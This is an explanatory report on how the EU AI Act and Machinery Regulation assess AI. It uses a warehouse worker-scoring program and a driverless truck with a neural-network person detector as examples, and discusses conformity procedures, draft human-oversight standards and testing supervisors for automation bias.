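Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the software's purpose, design, data, test results and risk management, the standards the provider applied, and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Human oversight appears in several parts of the documentation. The risk management section records it as a measure that reduces a particular risk. Annex IV separately requires an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including technical help for interpreting its output. The documentation must also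 contain the instructions for use, which explain what the employer's own staff have to do.

An entry for the risk of faulty scanners might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | A scanner fault lowers a picker's score, and the picker loses shifts |
| Severity | Two shifts, or €224, for each week affected |
| Frequency before any measure | 40 in 1,000 weekly scores |
| Design measure | The software ignores gaps during which a scanner reported an error; 12 wrong scores remain |
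| Oversight measure in the software | The software withholds scores below 70 until a team leader confirms or corrects them |
| Help with interpretation | The screen shows the time and place of each long gap, and other pickers' gaps in the same aisle |
| Oversight measure for the employer | Give a trained team leader 15 minutes for each withheld score and access to the maintenance log |
| Test of the oversight measures | 20 team leaders reviewed 120 withheld scores; on average, they corrected 7 of the 12 wrong ones and changed 2 of the 108 right ones |
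| Remaining risk | 5 in 1,000, against a limit of 8 |
| Instructions for use | "Do not use a withheld score for shifts, pay or warnings. If you cannot review it in time, use the picker's previous shift pattern." |

The row on the employer's measure is the weakest part of the entry. A site with 50 pickers would have about six withheld scores a week, and reviewing them would take the team leader an hour and a half. The provider can write this review time into the instructions, which Article 26 requires the employer to follow. But if the employer allows only two minutes for each score, the test result no longer describes what happens at the site.

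An entry such as "A human reviews all scores" could look complete, but it leaves out who reviews the scores, what they see, how long they have and how many errors they catch. Without those details, nobody could tell how much the review reduces the risk.

### Internal control, declaration and registration

As CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) notes, a conformity assessment can also show that a product does not meet the requirements. The provider then has to fix the problem before selling the product.

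Article 43 prescribes internal control for the scoring software. Annex VI sets out the procedure, in which the provider does the following:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. This is the set of procedures by which the company designs, tests and corrects its products.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
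3. It verifies that the way it actually developed the software, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

For the sample entry, the second check would compare the withheld scores and the gap display with Article 14. The third would show whether the version on sale withholds scores below 70. An employee can do these checks, and the Act does not require that person to be independent of the team that built the software.

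The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. It must also register itself and the software in a public EU database before the sale. Public authorities must register their use of the software, but private employers do not have to.

The public entry includes the declaration, the instructions for use and a short description of how the software works. The provider keeps the technical documentation and must give it to the authorities on request. A picker or union could read in the public entry that a team leader should have 15 minutes for each withheld score, and compare that with what happens in the warehouse. They could not see the test result or the provider's limit of 8 wrong scores.

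### Changes to the software

The provider must assess the software again after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the software's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Correcting a spelling mistake on the dashboard would not require a new assessment. Adding heart-rate data from wristbands probably would, because the software would process a new kind of personal data with new risks. Approving withheld scores automatically after an hour probably would too, because that removes a control the assessment relied on. Software that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

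If the scoring software uses another company's language model, its provider is still responsible for the final product's compliance. An update to that model could change the scores even if the provider has changed nothing itself, so the provider would have to check whether its old test results still hold.

An employer can also take on a provider's duties under Article 25. This happens in three situations:

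| What the employer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | The warehouse company rebrands the scoring software and offers it to other warehouses |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | It has a contractor retrain the scoring model on data about sick leave |
| Changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk | It sets up a general writing assistant to rank pickers for dismissal |

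An employer that becomes a provider would need its own risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. The original provider must generally cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. An employer does not become a provider by adjusting a setting as the instructions allow, such as moving a threshold from 70 to 72 when the permitted range is 60 to 75.

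The rule about changing a system's purpose may surprise employers most, because a manager can get a general AI assistant to rank staff by writing a few sentences, without buying or building anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 requires supervisors to be able to interpret and override a system's output, but it does not specify how a provider should test this. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to provide such details. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, lists the draft's contents.

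The draft divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. A team leader who checks last week's scores would be doing a retrospective review, while one who responds to a flag about a possible rule breach would be intervening after an alert. Providers would also consider how quickly someone must react, what to do if real-time intervention is technically impossible, and what happens when supervisors have conflicting duties or are overloaded, as a recruiter with 18 seconds per file would be.

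A separate part covers measures that the provider leaves to the employer, the conditions for relying on them, and limits relating to the remaining risk. This could matter a great deal for the sample entry, where the software meets the provider's limit only if team leaders carry out the measures left to them.

The draft has one heading for awareness of automation bias and another for testing it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a serious test would be an important addition. Other headings cover training material, help with interpreting output, and the functions a supervisor needs to disregard, override or reverse an output and to bring the system to a safe state. The draft ends with requirements for the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

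DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The responsible European committee must resolve the comments from all participating countries and approve a final text. Until the Commission publishes the reference of the final standard, providers can use the draft as guidance but gain no presumption of conformity from it.

A related draft on risk management sets out the overall process, in which a provider identifies a risk, chooses measures and judges the remaining risk. The oversight draft has a section on fitting human supervision into that process. Another related draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers the logs a system should keep, including events that could indicate a substantial modification and events that help the employer monitor the system. For the scoring software, a useful log would record each withheld score, what the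 team leader did with it and which version of the software produced it. The provider could then compare corrections made in actual use with the 7 out of 12 in its test.

The drafts are not yet fully consistent. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a single draft still covered logging, transparency and human oversight in December 2025. The committee has since given human oversight its own document, but the risk management draft of May 2026 still cites the combined version under its old title. Such references are easy to correct. It is more important that the documents agree on substance, such as how much risk reduction a provider may attribute to human oversight.

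### What a presumption of conformity would establish

If the provider complied with the final standard, the software would be presumed to comply with Article 14, and anyone who thought otherwise would have to show why. An annex to the standard lists which parts of the Act each clause covers, and the presumption applies only to those parts.

The presumption would not mean that team leaders in a particular warehouse catch wrong scores, or that their employer gives them 15 minutes to review each score. It also would not mean that the scores are accurate or the training data fair, which are subjects for other standards. Data protection, equality and employment law apply separately, so the presumption would not show that the employer may lawfully cut someone's shifts because of a score.

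The standard also matters less to a provider of employment software than to one that sells face recognition. For biometric systems, applying harmonised standards in full can allow a provider to choose internal control instead of assessment by a notified body. A provider of employment software uses internal control whether or not it applies the standard, so the standard would mainly offer legal certainty and a ready-made method.

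The standard may not be ready in time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators set fixed start dates for the rules instead of waiting for standards to be published. If there is no harmonised standard by 2 December 2027, the provider will have to rely on other evidence. The Commission can also adopt *common specifications*, its own technical rules, which give a similar presumption.

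### Should providers assess their own software?

The provider classifies the software, sets the limit for acceptable risk, designs the test of human oversight and signs the declaration, even though it profits from the sale and a wrong score harms the picker. In a 2021 joint opinion on the original AI Act proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for outside assessment of high-risk AI in general, partly because its risks were not yet fully understood, but legislators required it only for some systems.

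An independent assessor reading the sample entry might ask why 8 wrong scores in 1,000 are acceptable when each costs a picker €224. They might also question whether a quiet test with 20 team leaders represents a night shift before Christmas. An employee of the provider could raise the same points, but may hesitate if the answer would delay the launch.

One argument against verification is its cost. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the price of an average high-risk system at about €170,000 and the cost of verifying its compliance at €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the price. That is a weak argument against a single check, but repeated checks are a bigger problem because providers change software far more often than manufacturers redesign trucks. At those rates, four substantial modifications a year could cost up to €30,000 to verify, and the provider might have to delay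 each new version, including versions that fix unfair scores.

The shortage of assessors is a better reason for internal control, at least for now. The Digital Omnibus cites delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment. ETUC's newsletter reports that Commission representatives also blamed a shortage of technical expertise for the late standards. Legislators explained in the AI Act's preamble that existing certifiers had experience of product safety, whereas these systems pose different kinds of risk. Someone who can test a truck's brakes may not be able to tell whether a scoring formula disadvantages workers with a disability. A certificate from an inexperienced assessor could impress buyers without making the software any better.

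Defenders of internal control also point to market surveillance. Authorities can demand the technical documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. They can order corrections, withdraw a product, or reclassify a system if its provider has wrongly used the exemption in Article 6(3). Providers that breach their duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is the central authority for market surveillance and complaints.

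Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority, but this protection comes after the sale and is much less useful when nobody notices the harm. A picker whose score falls from 81 to 62 may blame themselves rather than the software, and the test results that would support a complaint are in a file that the picker cannot see.

The objection is therefore strong in principle, but compulsory outside assessment would achieve little until there are competent assessors and a usable standard. Even then, it would solve only part of the problem, because an assessor who approved the software would not know how much time a particular employer gives its team leaders to supervise it.

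Without any change in the law, a warehouse company can make independent certification a condition of purchase, and a German works council could ask for it before agreeing to the software. CEN-CENELEC's 2024 report identifies ISO/IEC 17065, an existing international standard for certification bodies, as the preferred basis for outside assessment of high-risk AI. The Commission can also make assessment by notified bodies compulsory for employment systems without a new law. Under Article 43, it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

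## How are machines that use AI assessed?

The provider of the picking software assesses its own product, but a manufacturer whose truck uses machine learning to recognise people may need a notified body to assess it. Suppose a new driverless truck detects people in two ways. A laser scanner near the floor stops the truck when anything enters a zone two metres ahead. A camera sends images to a neural network, a model trained on labelled pictures to tell people from pallets, which can spot a picker ten metres away. From 20 January 2027, the manufacturer must show that such a truck meets the Machinery Regulation.

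### From hazards to protective measures

In Annex III of the Regulation, the European Union sets out a risk assessment with five steps, which the manufacturer repeats until the remaining risk is acceptable:

1. *Set the limits.* The truck carries pallets indoors at up to 1.5 metres per second, in aisles that pickers also use. The manufacturer must consider foreseeable misuse too, such as pickers riding on the forks.
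2. *Identify the hazards.* The truck could hit a picker who is crouching behind a pallet.
3. *Estimate the risks.* A collision could crush a foot, and people step in front of the truck many times a day.
4. *Evaluate them.* Without protection, this risk is too high.
5. *Reduce them.* The manufacturer chooses protective measures in a fixed order of priority.

The manufacturer must first remove the hazard through design or reduce it as far as possible, for example by limiting the truck's speed. It must then add protective devices, such as the scanner, for the risk that remains. It may rely on information only after these two steps. This could be a warning that the scanner cannot detect an arm reaching out from a shelf, or an instruction to train the pickers. A manufacturer can't make up for weak brakes by telling pickers to wear bright vests. It can't rely on the control-room operator either,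 since the truck has to protect people by itself.

If the manufacturer intends the truck's behaviour to evolve after sale, the assessment must include the hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from this. For example, a truck that keeps stopping for a plastic curtain might learn to ignore the curtain, and then also ignore a picker in a plastic raincoat. Under section 1.2.1, the manufacturer must fix the limits of the safety functions in advance, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. These limits allow the truck to learn a faster route but not to shrink its detection zone. The truck must also stay within its defined task and area, and be correctable at any time.

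The results go into the technical documentation, which the manufacturer keeps for at least ten years. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the documentation describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

### Why learned detectors are hard to assess

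*Functional safety* is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a scanner triggering the brakes. Engineers traditionally assess it by estimating how often hardware parts will fail at random. They treat software faults as design mistakes, which careful development and testing can prevent. They express the required reliability as a grade, such as a *performance level* from a to e.

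Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* why these methods do not suit complex learned models. They work for KAN, Germany's occupational safety and standardisation commission, and BAuA, its federal occupational safety institute, and wrote when the Regulation was still a draft. A learned model can make a dangerous mistake even if its code contains no error, because it may have learned a strategy its designers did not intend. The training pictures show only some of the situations in which the camera will be used. Designers have often been unable to explain a model's behaviour satisfactorily, even afterwards. Mattiuzzo and colleagues add that a model can be hard to assess even if it no longer learns.

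Testing alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Performance level d, a common target for the systems driverless trucks use to detect people, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The level was designed for faults in control systems rather than misread images. If the camera had to be equally reliable, and 20 people an hour stepped in front of the truck, the camera could miss at most one in 20 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would have to test about 60 million encounters without a miss (three divided by the permitted miss rate), which would take 19 years at six encounters a minute, day and night. The people in the test would also have to be as varied as those in real warehouses, and a retrained model might need a new test.

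Manufacturers can avoid much of this difficulty by ensuring that the learned model's mistakes cannot cause a collision. Mattiuzzo and colleagues compare two driverless vehicles that learn to navigate better as they work. In the first, protective sensors and conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions, so engineers can assess the risk with proven methods. In the second, a model that nobody can interpret adjusts the speed and keeps learning. They consider the first compatible with the 2006 machinery directive and the second incompatible, at least until there are recognised ways of developing and checking such models.

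The truck in the example could resemble either vehicle, depending on its speed. Suppose it takes half a second to react and then slows by one metre per second every second. From 1.5 metres per second, it stops within 1.9 metres, inside the scanner's two-metre zone. The camera helps the truck slow down early, but the scanner still prevents a collision if the camera misses someone. From 2 metres per second, the truck needs 3 metres to stop, and the scanner would react too late. The picker's safety would then depend on the neural network, so a manufacturer that wants to advertise a faster truck has much more to prove.

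Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace sometimes use another approach, combining evidence about design, testing and monitoring into a case for safety. Mattiuzzo and colleagues note that this kind of assessment depends mainly on the manufacturer's process and less on verifiable properties of the product. They think the criteria for such a case must first be shown to be complete and reliable.

### KAN's position on explanations and safe states

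KAN brings together German employers, unions, federal and state governments and accident insurers, so its positions are shared by employers and unions. Its *Eckpunkte des Arbeitsschutzes zur KI-Normung* (2025) sets out, for the people who write standards, what occupational safety requires of AI. KAN accepts that established functional-safety methods still cannot describe and assess some kinds of AI, but it wants standards committees to keep the same level of protection and adapt the methods where they can.

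KAN says that AI systems that can affect workers' safety or health should be explainable to an appropriate degree. It cites an international definition, under which an explainable system can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. For the truck, this could mean that a technician can find out whether the camera failed to detect a picker or detected the picker but measured the distance wrongly. The position also covers systems that affect how people work, such as the software that assigns tasks to pickers.

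Explanations help after a mistake, but KAN also wants manufacturers to control mistakes as they happen. Better training data makes errors rarer, which KAN considers necessary but not sufficient for a safety function. The manufacturer must show that a wrong decision by the AI cannot make the whole system behave unsafely. The system must switch to a *safe state* if its uncertainty becomes too high during operation. For instance, if dust covers the truck's camera, the truck could stop or slow to a speed at which the scanner alone is sufficient.

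This principle is sound but difficult to apply. A neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong output, so the manufacturer needs a check that does not depend on the network's confidence estimate, such as a separate sensor. Stopping may also be unsafe on a ramp or in front of a fire exit. If the threshold is too cautious, the truck will stop often and the control-room operator will have more alerts to handle.

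### When the manufacturer needs a notified body

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always require a notified body. For those in Part B, the manufacturer can use internal control if it follows harmonised standards for that type of product that cover all the relevant requirements.

Point 5 of Part A covers safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". In this law, a *safety component* is sold separately, like a camera system that any truck manufacturer can buy, and it can also be software. Point 6 covers machines with a built-in system of this kind that has not been sold separately. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery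 Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confirm that under point 6 the notified body assesses only the built-in system. For a truck with a built-in detection system, the notified body would assess that system, and the manufacturer would assess the forks and the rest of the truck.

The Regulation's criteria for Part A help explain why it lists learned safety functions. A product belongs in Part A if it has a serious potential for harm and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both conditions apply to the truck's neural network. The Commission could later move the category to Part B, for example once adequate standards exist.

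Article 25(2) gives the manufacturer a choice of three procedures:

| Procedure | What the notified body does | When it suits a manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| EU type-examination, then internal production control (modules B and C) | Examines the design and certifies the type; the manufacturer makes sure that each unit matches it | It makes many identical trucks |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | Approves and monitors the company's system for design, production and testing | It has many models or changes them often |
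| Unit verification (module G) | Examines each individual machine | It builds a single truck to order |

A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years, according to the notified bodies' recommendations. Under all three procedures, the notified body's identification number follows the CE marking. A picker who sees this number on a truck could easily assume an independent expert has inspected the whole vehicle, when the expert may have examined only the detection system.

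### Does a frozen model evolve?

Many manufacturers would train the neural network, *freeze* it so that it stops learning, and install the same version in every truck. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen model falls under Part A.

The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that most machine learning in safety functions counts as self-evolving behaviour, including pre-trained neural networks, because the model evolved during training and the results appear when the machine is running. Intertek's shorter summary, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, calls this interpretation broader than many expect, which suggests that others in the industry assume a narrower one. Intertek sells assessment services and would gain business from the broad reading.

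The wording of the Regulation favours the narrow reading, under which only systems that keep changing in use count as self-evolving. If the term covered every learned model, "self-evolving behaviour" would add almost nothing to "machine learning" in points 5 and 6. The rules on risk assessment also refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" over the product's life, which is hard to apply to a model that never changes after sale.

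The broad reading fits the purpose of Part A better. As Mattiuzzo and colleagues explain, the main difficulties of assessing a neural network remain after it stops learning. The narrow reading also makes it easy to avoid outside assessment. A manufacturer could collect pictures from all its trucks, retrain the model every month and send each truck a new frozen version. The trucks' behaviour would keep changing even though no truck retrained its own model.

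How much depends on the answer varies with how the manufacturer obtains the detection system:

| | Frozen model counts as self-evolving | Frozen model does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Detection system sold separately | Part A, point 5: notified body compulsory | Part B, point 15, for devices that detect people: notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| Detection system built by the truck manufacturer for its own trucks | Part A, point 6: notified body compulsory for that system | Not in Annex I: the manufacturer assesses it alone |

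For a system sold separately, the dispute currently makes little practical difference. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity. A manufacturer whose system fell under Part B would therefore probably need a notified body too.

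On the narrow reading, no outside body has to check the neural network in a system built into the manufacturer's own trucks. Those trucks could also avoid the AI requirements that the Commission must add by 2028, because the AI Act classifies a safety component as high-risk only if the product it belongs to requires third-party assessment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a manufacturer of Part B machinery can't avoid the requirements by choosing internal control.

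The Commission's planned guide may settle this question, but according to IBF Solutions, the guide's editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions in October 2026. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer using a frozen model must either pay a notified body for an assessment it might not need or go without one and risk having to withdraw its trucks.

### What the truck must record

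If a truck hits someone, records of its software and decisions could show why. Section 1.2.1 requires two kinds of records:

| | Interventions and software versions | Safety-related decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Machines with control systems in general | Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy |
| Content | Data on interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Data on how software-based safety systems reach their decisions |
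| Retention | Five years after the upload | One year after collection |

An "intervention" here seems to mean a change to the machine's software or settings, such as a technician's adjustment, rather than a supervisor's order to stop.

Suppose the manufacturer uploads a new version of the detection software on 10 May, and two days later the truck crushes a picker's foot. The first record would show that the software had just changed, and the second could show that the camera had classified the picker as a pallet. But if a frozen model does not count as self-evolving, this section does not require the manufacturer to keep the second record.

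Both records serve "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine complies with Annex III, on a reasoned request from a national authority. The section does not give the injured picker, a safety representative, or the operator who restarted the truck access to the records. They can report the accident to the authority and ask it to obtain the data, but the authority decides whether to do so. They also need to act quickly, because the manufacturer may delete the decision data after a year, and an injury claim can easily take longer.

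Under the GDPR, the picker can ask for a copy of any video stored by the truck in which they are identifiable. National courts may be able to order a company to produce evidence. The employer can make access to operating data a condition of purchase, and may need the data to defend itself. According to Giovannone (2025), in *AI Act and Machinery Regulation*, an employer in Italy that lets staff use a non-compliant machine shares liability with the manufacturer unless the employer did not know about the defect and could not have recognised it with normal diligence.

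The restriction to one purpose also protects workers, because an employer would find it hard to justify using these records to rate how quickly operators restart trucks or to discipline those who are slow. A better rule would keep that protection but let injured workers and their representatives see the records of an accident.

### What changed in July 2026

Before July 2026, the truck was due to come under the Machinery Regulation, and its AI detection system was also due to come under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For products in Section B, the AI Act still determines which AI systems are high-risk, but most of its requirements no longer apply directly.

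The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*. These are rules that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the member states, either of which can block them. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its duties to run a quality management system, keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

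The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26, which contains the employer's duties. Under the AI Act, an employer using the truck's high-risk detection system would have had to assign competent supervisors and inform workers before introducing it. Those duties will still apply to the picking software, but no longer to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine. National workplace safety laws still require employers to assess risks and train staff. Giovannone expects employers to use the manufacturer's information to add technical notes to their risk assessments on how an autonomous machine's behaviour may evolve. But protection will vary more between countries than it would have under Article 26.

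### From January 2027 to August 2028

The rules on risk assessment, learning, records and notified bodies will all apply to the truck from 20 January 2027, while the Commission prepares the new requirements. Trucks that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before that date can still be sold. Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but according to the European Commission's minutes, manufacturers may need a supplementary certificate for new requirements on AI or cybersecurity.

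The Commission will later add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, including requirements on the quality of training data and on human oversight of AI specifically. Until the Regulation has its own harmonised standards for these requirements, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, which give a presumption of conformity. This offers little at present, because the requirements have not yet been added and key AI Act standards, including the one on human oversight, are still drafts.

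Notified bodies recommend that a body assessing self-evolving safety functions meet certain AI Act requirements for notified bodies, without needing full designation under that Act. They adopted this advice before the transfer and based it on an AI Act procedure that no longer covers machinery. So although the Machinery Regulation still requires an outside assessment, it is now less clear how a body should prove its competence in AI.

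### Simpler rules or weaker protection?

Parts of the machinery industry lobbied for the change, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an article by ETUC staff in Social Europe. They mainly argue that manufacturers should not have to prove twice that the same product is safe. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, describes the problem as one assessment for the AI component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. In principle, the manufacturer now needs only one assessment.

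The transfer saves less work than the phrase "double assessment" suggests, because the AI Act already let manufacturers combine much of the work, such as risk management and documentation, and let qualified machinery bodies check the AI requirements during their normal procedure. The two laws also overlap in confusing ways. For example, a "safety component" under the Machinery Regulation is sold separately, while under the AI Act it can also be a part that the manufacturer builds into its own machine. Both definitions remain in place after the transfer, because systems are still classified as high-risk under the AI Act.

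The ETUC paper describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to brake at the last moment. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. The paper warns that the Commission could weaken the AI Act's protections when it rewrites them for machinery, that standards cannot replace missing legal requirements, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as the forklift's automatic brake. The 2026 definition probably still includes that brake, because its purpose is to prevent injury. It excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, provided that a failure would not endanger anyone.

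Some of their criticism goes too far. The Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment and records of decisions for self-evolving systems, contrary to their claim that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in other products, such as lifts and toys, to August 2028, so the transfer is not the main reason for the wait until then.

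Their concern about the Commission's role is stronger. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI requirements would have applied automatically in August 2028. Now they will apply only if the Commission writes them in time and neither Parliament nor the member states object. EUROGIP similarly says that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

In its note *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN calls the change an amendment "presented at short notice" that remained contentious for a long time. In its 2025 position paper, KAN had asked committees for particular sectors, such as machinery, to wait for the general AI standards and build on them instead of inventing their own AI requirements. The Commission can still follow that advice by keeping the AI Act's requirements largely intact and adding only what machines need, such as rules for safe states.

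Manufacturers also wanted more time to meet the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements, which include parts of section 1.2.1. The Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that it did not expect a delay. According to IBF Solutions, ETUC opposed a delay because the hazards of remote access to machines were already known and companies that had done nothing since the rules were announced would not use extra time either.

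## Can an assessment test whether human supervision works?

An assessor can measure how far a driverless truck travels before it stops, and the law does not let the truck's safety depend on its supervisor. Software that scores workers, however, may be acceptable only because people supervise it. The provider of the picking software stays within its limit of 8 wrong scores in 1,000 only if team leaders correct at least 4 of the 12 that the software leaves. A test can measure how many they correct under particular conditions, such as 15 minutes per score, but it can't establish that every employer will provide those conditions. Providers and authorities therefore also need evidence from actual use.

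### Checklists and tests with people

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible checks. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm whether there is a stop button and whether the supervisor has had adequate training and been made aware of automation bias. At the other, researchers have people supervise the system for a set time and count how often they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

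*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) gives examples of checklist items. An assessor checks that an operator can take control of the system at any time, that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements, and that the system records actions and decisions. The picking software could pass all of these checks in a warehouse where team leaders confirm every score without reading it.

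| Question about the picking software | Checklist | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Can a team leader change a score? | Yes | Yes |
| Have team leaders had the training? | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Do team leaders notice wrong scores? | No | Yes, for the kinds of error in the test |
| Does their review leave fewer wrong scores than no review? | No | Yes, under the conditions of the test |
| Will a particular employer allow 15 minutes per score? | Only whether it has promised to | No |

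A checklist is cheap and easy to repeat, and it works better for finding bad supervision than for confirming good supervision. An assessor can tell without an experiment that team leaders can't override the system if the override button is missing, but team leaders who have the button may still never press it for the right reason.

Checklists can also become endlessly detailed. Langer and colleagues point out that items could cover the skills a supervisor needs or the longest time anyone should supervise without a break. But without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can usually argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

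Tests with people measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, since both the software and the staff change.

Neither method can determine how good supervision has to be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that "safe enough" has no ground truth. A test also requires someone to know which outputs are wrong. A maintenance log can prove that a scanner was faulty, but nothing comparable proves that an applicant's "poor cultural fit" score was wrong.

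Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. Choosing the method by how much the provider relies on supervision would make more sense. If the software met its limit without review, a checklist might be enough. The picking software meets its limit only because of the review, so its provider should have to show that the review works.

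The draft European standard on human oversight may not settle which method to use. Its section on testing for automation bias is less than a page long in DIN's edition, which leaves little room for a detailed experimental method.

### Should trials be compulsory?

While the AI Act was still a proposal, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) called for compulsory tests of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment. The simplest such test would compare the outcomes under supervision with what would have happened without it. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine from the same period proposed a specific method, *randomised controlled trials*, in which chance decides which participants work under which conditions. If team leaders could choose whether to use a new review screen, the most careful ones might choose it and make the screen look better than it is. Random allocation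 makes such differences between groups unlikely in a large enough trial.

A 2022 experiment by Walter and two colleagues shows why such tests are worthwhile. Participants received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of the algorithm helped more of them identify the bias, but did not improve their decisions on average. A checklist would probably still have given credit for the explanation. Feedback on participants' past decisions improved both their ability to identify the bias and their decisions.

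The two proposals differ on what should happen when supervision fails the test. Walter wanted the Act to limit or prohibit human oversight in such cases. The Parliament Magazine article concluded that a system should not be used in its current form if supervisors cannot prevent its biases. The second remedy protects pickers better, because only removing an ineffective review would leave 12 wrong scores in 1,000. The provider would also have to improve or withdraw the software.

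Article 9 of the final Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and to make sure the systems meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight. Legislators did not adopt compulsory trials, and the article does not require providers to test oversight with people.

Trials take time and expertise that a small software company may not have, and reliable conclusions often require several studies. Langer and colleagues suggest that standards could draw on *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies, so that not every provider has to start from nothing. A provider could also run new trials only for changes that affect what supervisors see or the kinds of errors the software makes.

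People who know they are being tested are likely to pay more attention than usual, and no pickers ask them for help in a test room. A trial will therefore tend to make supervision look better than it is, so a bad result is more convincing than a good one. The AI Act also lets providers test employment systems in real conditions for up to six months, with one possible extension. Providers need the authority's approval and participants' informed consent, and the system's decisions must be reversible.

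A trial of human supervision in one warehouse may be a poor guide to how well it works in another where team leaders have less time for it. But the provider can vary that time during the trial and state in the instructions for use what conditions the software needs. An employer that doesn't meet those conditions can then no longer rely on the trial's result.

These replies support compulsory trials for some systems but not all. A full trial would be excessive for software whose remaining errors are rare and easy to reverse. But if a product is acceptable only because people correct its errors, selling it without first measuring how well they do so is hard to defend.

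### Medical devices and nuclear control rooms

Regulators of some other products already expect tests with users before approval. Under IEC 62366-1, the main international standard for medical device usability, the manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, identifies mistakes that could cause harm, and improves the design through early tests. It then runs a *summative evaluation*, a final test of whether people can use the device safely. For an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, nurses might have to set a dose, respond to an alarm and notice a blocked tube.

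The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Participants should normally not work for the manufacturer. They should receive the same training as real users, then have time to forget some of it before the test. There is no fixed pass mark. The manufacturer examines every serious mistake, asks participants why it happened, and considers whether a better design would prevent it.

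A test with 15 people can reveal common problems, but it can't show that mistakes are rare. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will encounter it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Even if all 15 succeed, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 82% of users would succeed.

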